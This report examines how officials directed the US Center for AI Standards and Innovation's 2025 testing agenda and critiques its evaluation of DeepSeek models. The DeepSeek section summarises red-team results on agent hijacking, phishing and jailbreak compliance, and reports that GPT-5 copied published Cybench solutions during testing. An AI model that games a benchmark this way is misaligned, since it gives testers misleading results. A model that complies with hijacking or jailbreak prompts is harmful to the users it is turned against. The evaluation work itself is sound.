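# Political direction of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's evaluation agenda in 2025

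## The US government's AI testing center and how its work can be directed

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing artificial intelligence models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set the office up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it new work, chiefly testing Chinese models. Another policy that summer required American models sold to the government to be free of what the administration calls ideological bias. The two policies bring political subjects to a technical office and raise the question of whether a cabinet secretary or the White House can steer its findings.

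### Origin and chain of command

Congress founded NIST in 1901, when American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany and, by NIST's own account, held American industry back. Its work covers atomic clocks, the electric grid and computer chips. The Commerce Department has a broader and more political job. Its stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity", and some lawmakers worry that this mission could conflict with safety testing, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a summer 2026 article.

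The AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023 and grew out of President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The institute kept its name until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI, "under the direction of President Trump", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). It stayed inside NIST. The administration renamed it again in autumn 2026, as the NIST page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, but it is the same office, and most documents about it use the name CAISI.

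No statute lists CAISI's duties. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until such a bill passes, the center's place in government follows from the law governing NIST. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the President appoints the NIST director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary appoints all of NIST's other officers and employees. CAISI is a research unit "reporting directly to the NIST Director", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

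Formally, an instruction from the President passes through the Secretary and the NIST director before it reaches the head of CAISI. In practice the chain has often been shorter or looser. NIST had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, when the center changed its name, according to slides shown to its advisory committee a week later (NIST, 2025). *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the current NIST director, Arvind Raman, has also been acting head of CAISI since July 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

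### Money, staff and voluntary agreements

CAISI is much smaller than its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. The British institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Transformer puts the British staff at more than three times CAISI's and the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The budget ratio is lower there because Transformer includes a $10 million loan to CAISI from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

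IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned to it, or $26 million for a reduced version. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. The center's staff work in six small teams, including one for cyberattacks, one for chemical and biological risks, and one that compares American and foreign systems. None of the six teams was hiring at the end of September 2026.

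The center has no power to make a company hand over a model. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where the federal highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets standards based on them. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both companies later described security improvements they made after CAISI and the British institute found problems in their systems.

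Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that CAISI can test what the models are capable of. According to the same announcement, CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, the White House policy document of July 2025 that assigns AI tasks to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) likewise quotes a spokesperson on "updated" terms. The administration's change of priorities therefore altered the agreements that give CAISI access to American models.

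### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how secure it is or how it answers. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and businesses use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks.

Many evaluations rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that testers use to score and compare models. A benchmark might hold 500 programming problems, and a model's score would be the share it solves. In an automated evaluation, a computer grades the answers, and the grader is often a language model. This makes it easier to run the same test on many models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, stresses this advantage in its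 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network divides the technical work into steps: designing the protocol, experimenting to find how to get the best performance from the model, writing the code, running the test and debugging it.

The experimenting matters because a model's score depends on the software around it, such as the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets. Testers also have to read long transcripts to check whether a model failed because of a faulty question or succeeded by brute force. Two competent teams can give the same model different scores without either making a mistake.

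A score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without other models' scores, so CAISI's reports on Chinese models include a reference model, an American model that takes the same test. If a Chinese model scores 60 percent, it is behind an American model that scores 70 but ahead of an older or cheaper one that scores 58.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and users send requests to the developer's servers. Several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, publish their weights, so CAISI can test those models without asking the companies for anything. It needs an agreement to see an American company's closed model before release. This difference may partly explain why CAISI's public work has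 dealt so much with Chinese models, though the written directions it received also matter.

### Four stages at which officials can steer

An evaluation has four stages: choosing what to test, choosing the method, measuring the result, and releasing it, which covers both wording and publication. Engineers seldom decide alone what to test or what to tell the public, and someone outside the laboratory can interfere at each stage.

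In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory tests translation programs for hospitals. The health minister influences the choice of subject by telling the laboratory to test foreign firms' programs and leave the domestic ones for another year. An official influences the choice of method by insisting that the laboratory test with consent forms, which the domestic program handles better, instead of discharge letters, which the foreign program handles better.

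A ministry comparing foreign and domestic translation programs could distort either the measured result or its release. If the foreign program translates 84 of 100 documents correctly, the ministry could change the score to 74 before it goes into the table. It could also leave the 84 in the table but use the headline that the foreign program gets one document in six wrong, and report the domestic program's score of 85 only in an annex. On a sample of 100 documents, a score of 84 has a standard error of about 3.7 points (the square root of 0.84 × 0.16 / 100), so a one-point gap is no evidence that either program is better. The ministry could also withhold the report. Under Title 15, the NIST director "may" issue bulletins for the public "when necessary", which permits publication without requiring it.

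Control over appointments and money gives influence over all four stages at once. A director whom the Secretary appointed and can remove doesn't need a written order to know which subjects are welcome or which report should be delayed. The same is true of the staff who design the tests and check the numbers, if they come to think their jobs depend on the results. It takes evidence to establish how strong this pressure is in a given office, since many officials with insecure jobs report unwelcome findings anyway.

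Funding can also influence CAISI's work, and CAISI's funding is unusually easy to move. IFP suggests adding to what Congress appropriates for the center by drawing on NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, some 70 percent of which the leadership can reallocate, and on a Commerce Department fund for one-time expenses. But officials who control discretionary money can also fund some kinds of work and not others. The 2027 budget request already ties money to specific subjects. Of the $27 million requested, $16 million is for an expansion that includes rapid testing of the most advanced systems and evaluations of Chinese models.

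### Where direction ends and interference begins

It is proper for a cabinet secretary to choose what an agency studies. CAISI can't test every model in every way on $10 million or $15 million a year, so somebody has to set priorities, and it is reasonable for that to be an official whom voters can remove, at least indirectly. Congress also sets priorities whenever it funds one program and not another. When a Secretary tells CAISI to test Chinese models, the results are still open, and the models may turn out to be better or safer than the Secretary hoped.

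That defense has a weakness. If an agency looks for flaws only in foreign products, its published record will contain only foreign flaws, all of them real. A hospital in the invented case would be misled about which program to buy even though the laboratory had been honest throughout. This is tolerable because the choice of products is visible. Anyone can see what is missing from the list of tested products and complain, and a rival laboratory can test the missing ones.

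If a supervisor changes a score from 84 to 74, readers of the published table can't tell, and every later decision that relies on the table inherits the error. This includes the government's own decisions, because a Secretary who has had the figures changed no longer has a reliable source on whether a foreign model is dangerous. Supervisors do sometimes order corrections for good reasons, such as a bug in the grading code, but then the reason lies in the data and the laboratory can explain it in public.

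The choice of method falls between these cases. Like the choice of subject, it involves priorities that a minister may fairly have views on, such as whether price should count in a comparison or which dangers matter most. But it can also determine the result almost as surely as a false figure would. Suppose two models have equal ability, and each of five independent benchmarks is equally likely to put either one ahead. The chance that a given model leads on at least one benchmark is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97 percent. An official who sees all five scores before deciding which benchmark counts can therefore almost always choose the winner without reporting a false number.

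Timing is one of the better clues to whether an official set a priority or manipulated an evaluation. An official's influence on the method looks more like a priority if the testers chose the benchmark, the reference model and the grading rules before they saw any scores, and wrote down their reasons. Timing is only a clue, because someone who knows the field can often guess in advance which test will favor which model.

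AI evaluation has no settled professional standard to appeal to. CAISI has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST acknowledged there that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". A companion publication, introduced in NIST's *New Report*, aims to improve the statistics. Where experts still disagree about the right method, an official who prefers one for political reasons can usually find a respectable argument for it.

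Outsiders can get around the problem by rerunning the test with other choices, if they have access to the model. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and check what CAISI found, but checking its findings on an unreleased American model that a company has lent to the government with its safeguards removed requires the same access.

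## What the 2025 documents told the center to do

Four texts from 2025 record what the administration wanted from its AI testing office: an executive order in January, a reworded research agreement in March, a statement by the Commerce Secretary in June and the AI Action Plan in July. They became more specific over time. The January order doesn't mention the office, while the July plan names a country and a political party whose views the office should look for.

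### The January executive order

Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025) three days after taking office. Its stated policy is to maintain and extend American "dominance" in AI, with the aim of making the economy more competitive and the country more secure and of helping people flourish. According to its opening section, the country can keep its lead only with AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order takes its definition of artificial intelligence from an earlier statute and does not define ideological bias.

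Parts of the order applied to the AI Safety Institute without naming it. Trump told his advisers for science, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order, and he told agency heads to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The institute had grown out of Biden's order, so its whole program was open to review.

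Trump also gave the three advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The Commerce Secretary was not guaranteed a role in writing it, because the advisers could choose which departments to involve. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees how agencies carry out the plan, according to the House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). CAISI's longest list of tasks therefore came from the White House, two levels above the agency that runs the center.

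### The March research agreement

In March 2025, language from the January order appeared in the cooperative research agreement that NIST signs with members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium, which includes companies, universities and other organizations. Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version, and Genevieve Smith (2025) summarized the changes in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*. In the new version, NIST told researchers to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", three ideas taken from the January order. NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected members to bring. The previous agreement had encouraged researchers to identify bias and discrimination in models' answers.

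Of the four texts, the agreement comes closest to assuming a finding, because the goal of reducing ideological bias presupposes that models have it. But the agreement bound outside partners who volunteered their work, and it set a research priority but did not specify what anyone should report.

It is hard to establish whether the directive on ideological bias changed any research. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported in April that it had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners. But NIST never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell what work, if any, members stopped after March.

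### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

At his confirmation hearing in January, Lutnick had praised NIST for having "some of the greatest scientists in the world", as Fortune (2025) reported. His June statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce released, is harsher about the work those scientists had done under Biden. In it Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though he gave no example. He then assigned CAISI six duties:

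- to write guidelines on AI security with the rest of NIST and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- to assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely people use foreign ones, and where the international competition stands;
- to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave;
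- to develop evaluation methods and run evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office;
- to represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and to work for US "dominance" of international AI standards.

In the duty on national security, Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" seems to rule out dangers that testers can't yet show in a working model, though these dangers had been a large part of what people meant by AI safety. But the three examples are technical subjects, and tests on them can embarrass an American company as easily as a Chinese one.

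Lutnick's statement doesn't mention China, the Communist Party or ideological bias. "Malign foreign influence" could cover propaganda, but he put it next to backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", which suggests that he meant sabotage at least as much as slanted answers. Committee staff left foreign influence out when they summarized his six tasks for the House hearing. The White House added the explicit test of political content seven weeks after the statement.

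The last duty is odd for a testing office, because the center is supposed to both compare American and foreign models and argue for American interests to foreign governments and in standards bodies. Lutnick also told the center to work regularly with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

### The sixteen tasks in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommended actions, and over 25 of them name NIST, according to slides that NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted 17 mentions of CAISI. That count matches the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws and policies. One of the 17 lines appears twice, so there are 16 separate tasks. They fall into technical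 security work, assessment of foreign models and tests of political content.

| Kind of work | Task that involves CAISI | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers | CAISI |
| Security | Build and update national security evaluations (listed twice) | Shared with security agencies and research institutions |
| Security | Hold meetings on evaluation methods at least twice a year | CAISI |
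| Security | Publish guidelines so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI |
| Security | Research how models work inside, how to control them and how to harden them against attack | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA |
| Security | Organize a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses | Shared with four federal agencies and academic partners |
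| Security | Help American developers protect their work from hackers and insiders | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies |
| Security | Write standards for high-security data centers | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST |
| Security | Set up a center for sharing information on AI threats | Homeland Security |
| Security | Write an intelligence-community standard on AI assurance | Director of National Intelligence |
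| Security | Prepare incident response teams for failures of AI systems | NIST, including CAISI |
| Security | Be available for consultation when an agency has a cybersecurity incident | None named |
| Security | Recruit leading AI researchers | None named |
| Foreign models | Examine adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and malign influence, and compare them with American ones | CAISI |
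| Foreign models | Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Shared with intelligence agencies, the Energy Department and the White House |
| Political content | Study Chinese frontier models for agreement with the Communist Party and for censorship | Commerce, through CAISI |

Thirteen of the sixteen tasks are technical security work, and most of those would fit in a plan by either party. But this count understates the importance of the political task, because in many of the others CAISI is only one of several agencies named. It leads only three evaluations itself, one of frontier models with their developers and two of foreign models, covering adversaries' systems and the political content of Chinese models.

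The plan also separates the political task from the two security evaluations, which are in a section on national security risks near the end. The test for Party positions is near the beginning, in a section on free speech and American values. Next to it are instructions to strike several topics from NIST's risk management framework and to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". The Chinese test was evidently meant as part of the plan's argument about speech, at least as much as a security measure.

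Formally, these are all recommendations. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, pointed out in its summary that the plan's key proposals "are just that". NIST has treated them as more binding. When it reopened the consortium to new members in 2026, it described the new work as "mandated by" the plan, and its slides for the advisory committee match the center's projects to lines of the plan. Given its chain of command, NIST has little reason to treat the recommendations as optional.

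### What "as appropriate" leaves open

The line on political content directs CAISI to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of Chinese frontier models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The research is unconditional, but publication is required only when appropriate, and the plan doesn't specify who decides that. If CAISI's director and the Commerce Secretary disagreed about releasing a report, this line would not help the director.

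The plan doesn't list models or talking points, set a deadline, or prescribe a benchmark or reference model. It doesn't require CAISI to put the same questions to American models, though nothing prevents it. The White House thus chose the subject but left the method to the center. This gave CAISI enough room that NIST's slides list, under this line, both its general report on the Chinese developer DeepSeek and a separate item on DeepSeek and Party narratives.

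The phrase "as appropriate" may be harmless. Government lawyers use it routinely, and it appears in the January order too. CAISI could have good reasons to hold a report back, such as poor work or the risk of showing attackers how to exploit a model. But the phrase also permits selective release. Suppose CAISI studied eight Chinese models, found strong agreement with the Party in three, and published only those three reports. Each report would be accurate, but a reader would conclude that Chinese models generally repeat the Party line.

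The only evaluation results the plan mentions publishing are those on Chinese political content. Its lines on evaluating frontier models and adversaries' systems for security risks don't mention publication. In its slides, NIST describes sharing evaluation results confidentially with developers and distributing national security findings to partners inside the government. Someone relying only on the publications the plan mentions would learn more about how DeepSeek's model answers questions about Taiwan than about whether an American model can help attack a power grid.

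### Whether the texts assume the answer

One could argue that these directions decided the outcome before anyone ran a test. They call the developers' country an adversary, speak of "malign" influence and name the party whose line the testers should look for. The center's stated goals add to the suspicion, because an office with those goals benefits when the Chinese model does badly. NIST's slides list five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, making the world more receptive to American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI and protecting it from adversaries.

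None of the 2025 documents contains a score, a threshold or a conclusion for CAISI to reach. The AI Action Plan calls for evaluating "potential" vulnerabilities and the "possibility" of backdoors, so a tester can report that there are none. It also calls for assessments of American systems, on the expectation that the dangers of American frontier models would later appear in foreign ones. This gave CAISI a reason to test the American models first.

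Testers are normally told what to look for, and they can still report that they didn't find it, as when a customs laboratory checks toys from a particular country for lead and finds none. The government had practical reasons for wanting such checks on Chinese models. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in *Noteworthy* (2025), the think tank's line-by-line commentary on the plan, that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage. Oliver Guest of IAPS recalled that DeepSeek had caught many policymakers off guard, although some open sources had discussed the company months before. Officials at the State and Commerce Departments had also run censorship tests on Chinese models before the plan appeared.

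The comparison with toys fails in two ways. First, someone has to decide which statements count as Party talking points, whereas chemists agree on what lead is. Any government's list of positions will include some that are true and some that many people elsewhere share. Second, the limit a customs laboratory uses usually applies to domestic toys too, but the plan gives CAISI no matching task for American models. It leaves their political slant to federal purchasing rules.

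The documents therefore show that officials chose the subject of the evaluations, and did so unevenly. They can't show whether anyone altered a result. An official who wanted a different number would be unlikely to ask for it in a public plan, so the absence of such a request doesn't prove that nobody made one. Hostile language about China doesn't prove that somebody did, either. Evidence of whether results were altered has to come from the tests, from outsiders who rerun them and from people who were involved in them.

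### Subjects that dropped out

The clearest loss from the agenda is work on bias against groups of people. Smith, who founded a responsible AI program at Berkeley, objected that bias is a measurable defect and that ignoring it makes products worse. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English, including Indian and African American English. Its answers to the other varieties were 9 percent worse on comprehension and 25 percent worse on demeaning content than its answers to standard American and British English. If a public benefits office used such a chatbot, some applicants would get poorer service because of how they write.

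Supporters of the administration think the earlier research was political. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), AI ethicists pick out examples of bias to demand adjustments that leave models more biased than before. The two sides disagree about what a fair model would do as much as about the measurements. A lower comprehension score for Indian English is a performance gap, and it's hard to see what is ideological about reporting it. Another study that Smith cites is a harder case. It found that an image generator shows women in 16 percent of its pictures of financial analysts, although they hold 43.9 percent of the jobs. A tester has to decide whether pictures should match the workforce before calling that an error.

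The center's new name also dropped the word "safety". In an opinion article published a month after the renaming, Paulo Carvao (2025) interpreted the change as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The website Just Security noted that the Action Plan tends to avoid the word but gives CAISI a broad role in testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Much of the institute's earlier work continued. It had set up a taskforce of security agencies to test models for national security risks, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the taskforce kept growing under CAISI.

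Britain narrowed its agenda at about the same time. In February 2025 its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias or on disinformation spread with AI, as Fortune reported. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized governments in different countries for studying harms that threaten the state while neglecting those that AI has most clearly caused, such as discrimination. The British change makes it less likely that Trump's politics alone explain the American cuts, though it doesn't explain the phrase "ideological bias", which was the administration's own.

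Some of the missing subjects later returned under a different framing. The new consortium task groups that NIST announced in 2026 include one on bias effects and the limitations of generative AI. It works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. The stated aim is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so the misinformation research now serves a different group from the one Smith had in mind.

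### How policy researchers received the assignments

Most specialists were relieved, because people in the field had doubted before June that the center would survive, and the plan made it the government's main evaluator of frontier models. Withers hoped that it could now recruit and work with industry with "renewed confidence and credibility". Researchers at IAPS were also pleased but warned that no law protected the center and that it would need adequate resources for its many tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation, which had applauded the removal of diversity and climate change from federal AI standards, also welcomed CAISI's security role.

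The test for Party positions drew little opposition. Michael Depp, also at the Center for a New American Security, called it "a great first step" and wanted the government to support people who release Chinese models with the censorship trained out of them. Depp also called for public evaluations, which the line does not promise. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* welcomed the government's interest; the newsletter had run its own evaluations of Chinese models since 2023. It was less comfortable with the neighboring demand that AI should objectively reflect truth, and asked whether declaring any model truthful is itself a social engineering agenda. Withers had a similar doubt about the purchasing rule, because ideological bias "can be in the eye of the beholder".

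Two reviewers pointed to domestic gaps in the plan. Oscar Delaney of IAPS thought it provided meaningful oversight of foreign developers but demanded relatively little openness from American ones, and suggested legal protection for whistleblowers at American companies. The Foundation for American Innovation said the plan lacked a strategy to counter the American government's use of AI for surveillance and censorship. That gap is notable because the plan's section on free speech directs CAISI to look for censorship in Chinese models.

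In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger thezvi thought the proposals were far better than the rhetoric around them, but had a few concerns where the wording was ambiguous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was enthusiastic about the national security evaluations, but cautioned in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. For the line on Chinese models, that meant CAISI's staff would have to decide which models to test, which American models to compare them with and what to ask.

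## The September 2025 tests of DeepSeek: capability, cost and security

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, 69 days after the White House released the AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), it was the first time a government agency had comprehensively compared the Chinese company's models with leading American ones. DeepSeek was already a political issue, as lawmakers had written to Lutnick on 1 August about security flaws in its products and allegations that it helps China's military (U.S. Senate, 2025).

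Outside tests support most of CAISI's measurements. Critics have a better case against its choice of American models for comparison and the way NIST and Lutnick described the results to the public.

### Seven models and 19 benchmarks

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: R1, which made the company famous in January 2025; R1-0528, a revision of R1; and V3.1, released in August. It compared them with four American models: Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 mini, and the open-weight gpt-oss. According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation used 19 benchmarks. Thirteen measured performance, and the others dealt with security and political answers.

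Some of the benchmarks are public. CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and keeps them private. It has a good reason to do so, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. However, outsiders cannot rerun the private tests. Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, called the practice "advocacy research" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the most detailed attack on the report. He has a stake in the matter, since he publishes open models with the usual refusals removed. His objection to private tests does little to weaken the main capability findings, which rest largely on two public benchmarks.

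According to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the model weights itself instead of using the developers' services. That can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4. Running the weights itself kept DeepSeek from noticing the tests or reacting to them. It also meant that CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without the filters the company adds on its own service, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 probably had their makers' filters in place.

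NIST reported mostly ratios in its press release. Ticong and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* give many of the underlying rates.

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | Gap in points | Rates from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | V3.1: 40% | GPT-5: 74% | 34 | Ticong |
| Software bugs fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | Best: 67% | 12 | Ticong |
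| Hijacked agent tried to steal two-factor login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | 33 | Ticong |
| Hijacked agent wrote phishing emails | V3.1: 48% | Leading model: 0% | 48 | Daily Security Review |
| Model complied with malicious requests under a jailbreak | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | 86 | NIST |

### Software and hacking tasks

NIST wrote that the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cyber work. This appears to be a relative figure, not a gap of 20 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real past bugs in open-source software, the best American model scored 67 percent and DeepSeek 55, a gap of 12 points, or 22 percent more. On Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string, GPT-5 scored 74 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40. That gap is 34 points,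 or 85 percent more, which is much larger than "over 20%" suggests. Daily Security Review gave a range of 20 to 80 percent more solved tasks, which also fits the relative reading.

Neither gap looks like chance. If CAISI ran all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3 points, and the 12-point gap is about four times that. Cybench is smaller, so the same calculation gives a standard error of about 10 points, and the 34-point gap is more than three times that.

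NIST later reported that CAISI staff had read transcripts of the Cybench runs and found three instances in which GPT-5 searched the internet for a published solution and copied the flag from it. They found no such instance for R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three counted as solved tasks in the September scores, removing them would lower GPT-5's result by at most 7.5 points and leave a gap of more than 26. The finding is embarrassing for an American model, so someone trying to protect the headline result would have had reason not to look for it or publish it.

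CAISI also limits how much text an agent may process in each attempt. It measures the limit in "weighted tokens", a unit it defined in an appendix to the DeepSeek report. (A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Using the same limit for every model can favor those that finish in fewer steps. CAISI's results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', as NIST acknowledged in a 2026 evaluation of a later DeepSeek model. CAISI's staff noticed that DeepSeek's self-reported scores differed from those of independent testers, especially in software engineering. According to Daily Security Review, they attributed the differences to the agent software, token budgets, available tools, randomness and variations in the dataset, and advised buyers to be careful with developers' own numbers.

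Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't answer to the US Commerce Secretary, also found in its own tests that open models were behind closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that through most of 2025 the leading open-weight models matched closed models released six to ten months before them. The study measured open-weight models in general, so it can't confirm any particular DeepSeek score.

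The differences were smaller outside software and hacking. NIST wrote that the best American model won on "almost every benchmark", but Daily Security Review describes narrower gaps in question answering and some tests of knowledge. V3.1 had improved on DeepSeek's earlier models, particularly at software engineering.

Hartford complained that CAISI compared a free model with expensive commercial ones. He asked why it had not tested Meta's Llama, Mistral, Falcon or older American models such as GPT-3. He was wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since it included gpt-oss. But gpt-oss is a single model, and a developer who needs downloadable weights learns little from GPT-5's lead. CAISI could defend its choice by pointing to the Action Plan, since testing the best models on each side is the natural way to compare American systems with those of adversaries. Testing GPT-3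 would have shown how much safer models have become since 2020, which is of little use to someone choosing a model in 2025.

### How an American model came out cheaper

Low prices were a large part of DeepSeek's reputation, so the cost result was the most surprising one in the report. NIST announced that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Axios identified it as GPT-5 mini. CAISI's method had five steps:

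1. It chose two models of similar ability. GPT-5 was well ahead of V3.1, so CAISI paired V3.1 with the smaller GPT-5 mini, explained why, and acknowledged that the match was imperfect.
2. It used all 13 performance benchmarks and left the security and political tests out.
3. It counted everything each model consumed to finish the tasks, including retries and calls to outside tools.
4. It applied the prices that companies charge for using the models over the internet.
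5. It compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance on each benchmark and averaged the results.

The third step is needed because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per job. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and needs 3 million tokens for a job, while model B costs $2 per million and needs 1 million. The job then costs $3 with A and $2 with B. Ticong reports that this is roughly what happened, because DeepSeek needed extra passes that used up much of its price advantage. GPT-5 mini's 35 percent saving means that V3.1 cost about 54 percent more, since 1 divided by 0.65 is 1.54.

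CAISI compared the cost of completing tasks and explained its method. Hartford misdescribed the result in dismissing it as an allegation that DeepSeek costs more "per token", with "no methodology provided", though there are better objections to CAISI's finding.

The choice of GPT-5 mini as the reference model for the cost comparison is open to question. CAISI had to look at scores before it could pair models with similar performance, so an official could have tried several American models and kept the cheapest. There's no sign that anybody did this, and a small model from the same company as GPT-5 is an obvious candidate. But NIST made the finding sound broader than it was. In a press release heading, it wrote that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", although the text below compares only one American model with one DeepSeek model and gives no cost figures for GPT-5, Opus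 4 or gpt-oss.

The prices are a bigger problem. Florence Muchai, in *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk*, objected that CAISI had used the prices of hosted services although anyone can run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines. People who do this pay for chips and electricity, and their cost per task depends on how heavily they use the hardware. This is a realistic option for a large company or a university, but for few individuals, because the full DeepSeek models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Most small users therefore pay for a hosted service anyway.

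Muchai also pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest models, for which the company had cut its prices by more than half. CAISI could hardly have done so, since DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on 29 September, one day before the report. But the cut shows how easily the cost comparison could reverse. If a newer model did the same work with the same number of tokens at half the price, GPT-5 mini would go from 35 percent cheaper to 30 percent more expensive (0.65 divided by 0.5 is 1.3).

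Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records what it costs to run AI agents through benchmarks, shows the same problem. It lists V3.1 twice on CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Both runs solved 20 percent of the tasks. The run listed as *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)* cost $12.55, at $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.70 per million output tokens, while the one listed as *DeepSeek V3.1* cost $4.38, at $0.20 and $0.80. The first run cost 2.9 times as much, a difference that would easily reverse CAISI's 35 percent cost difference.

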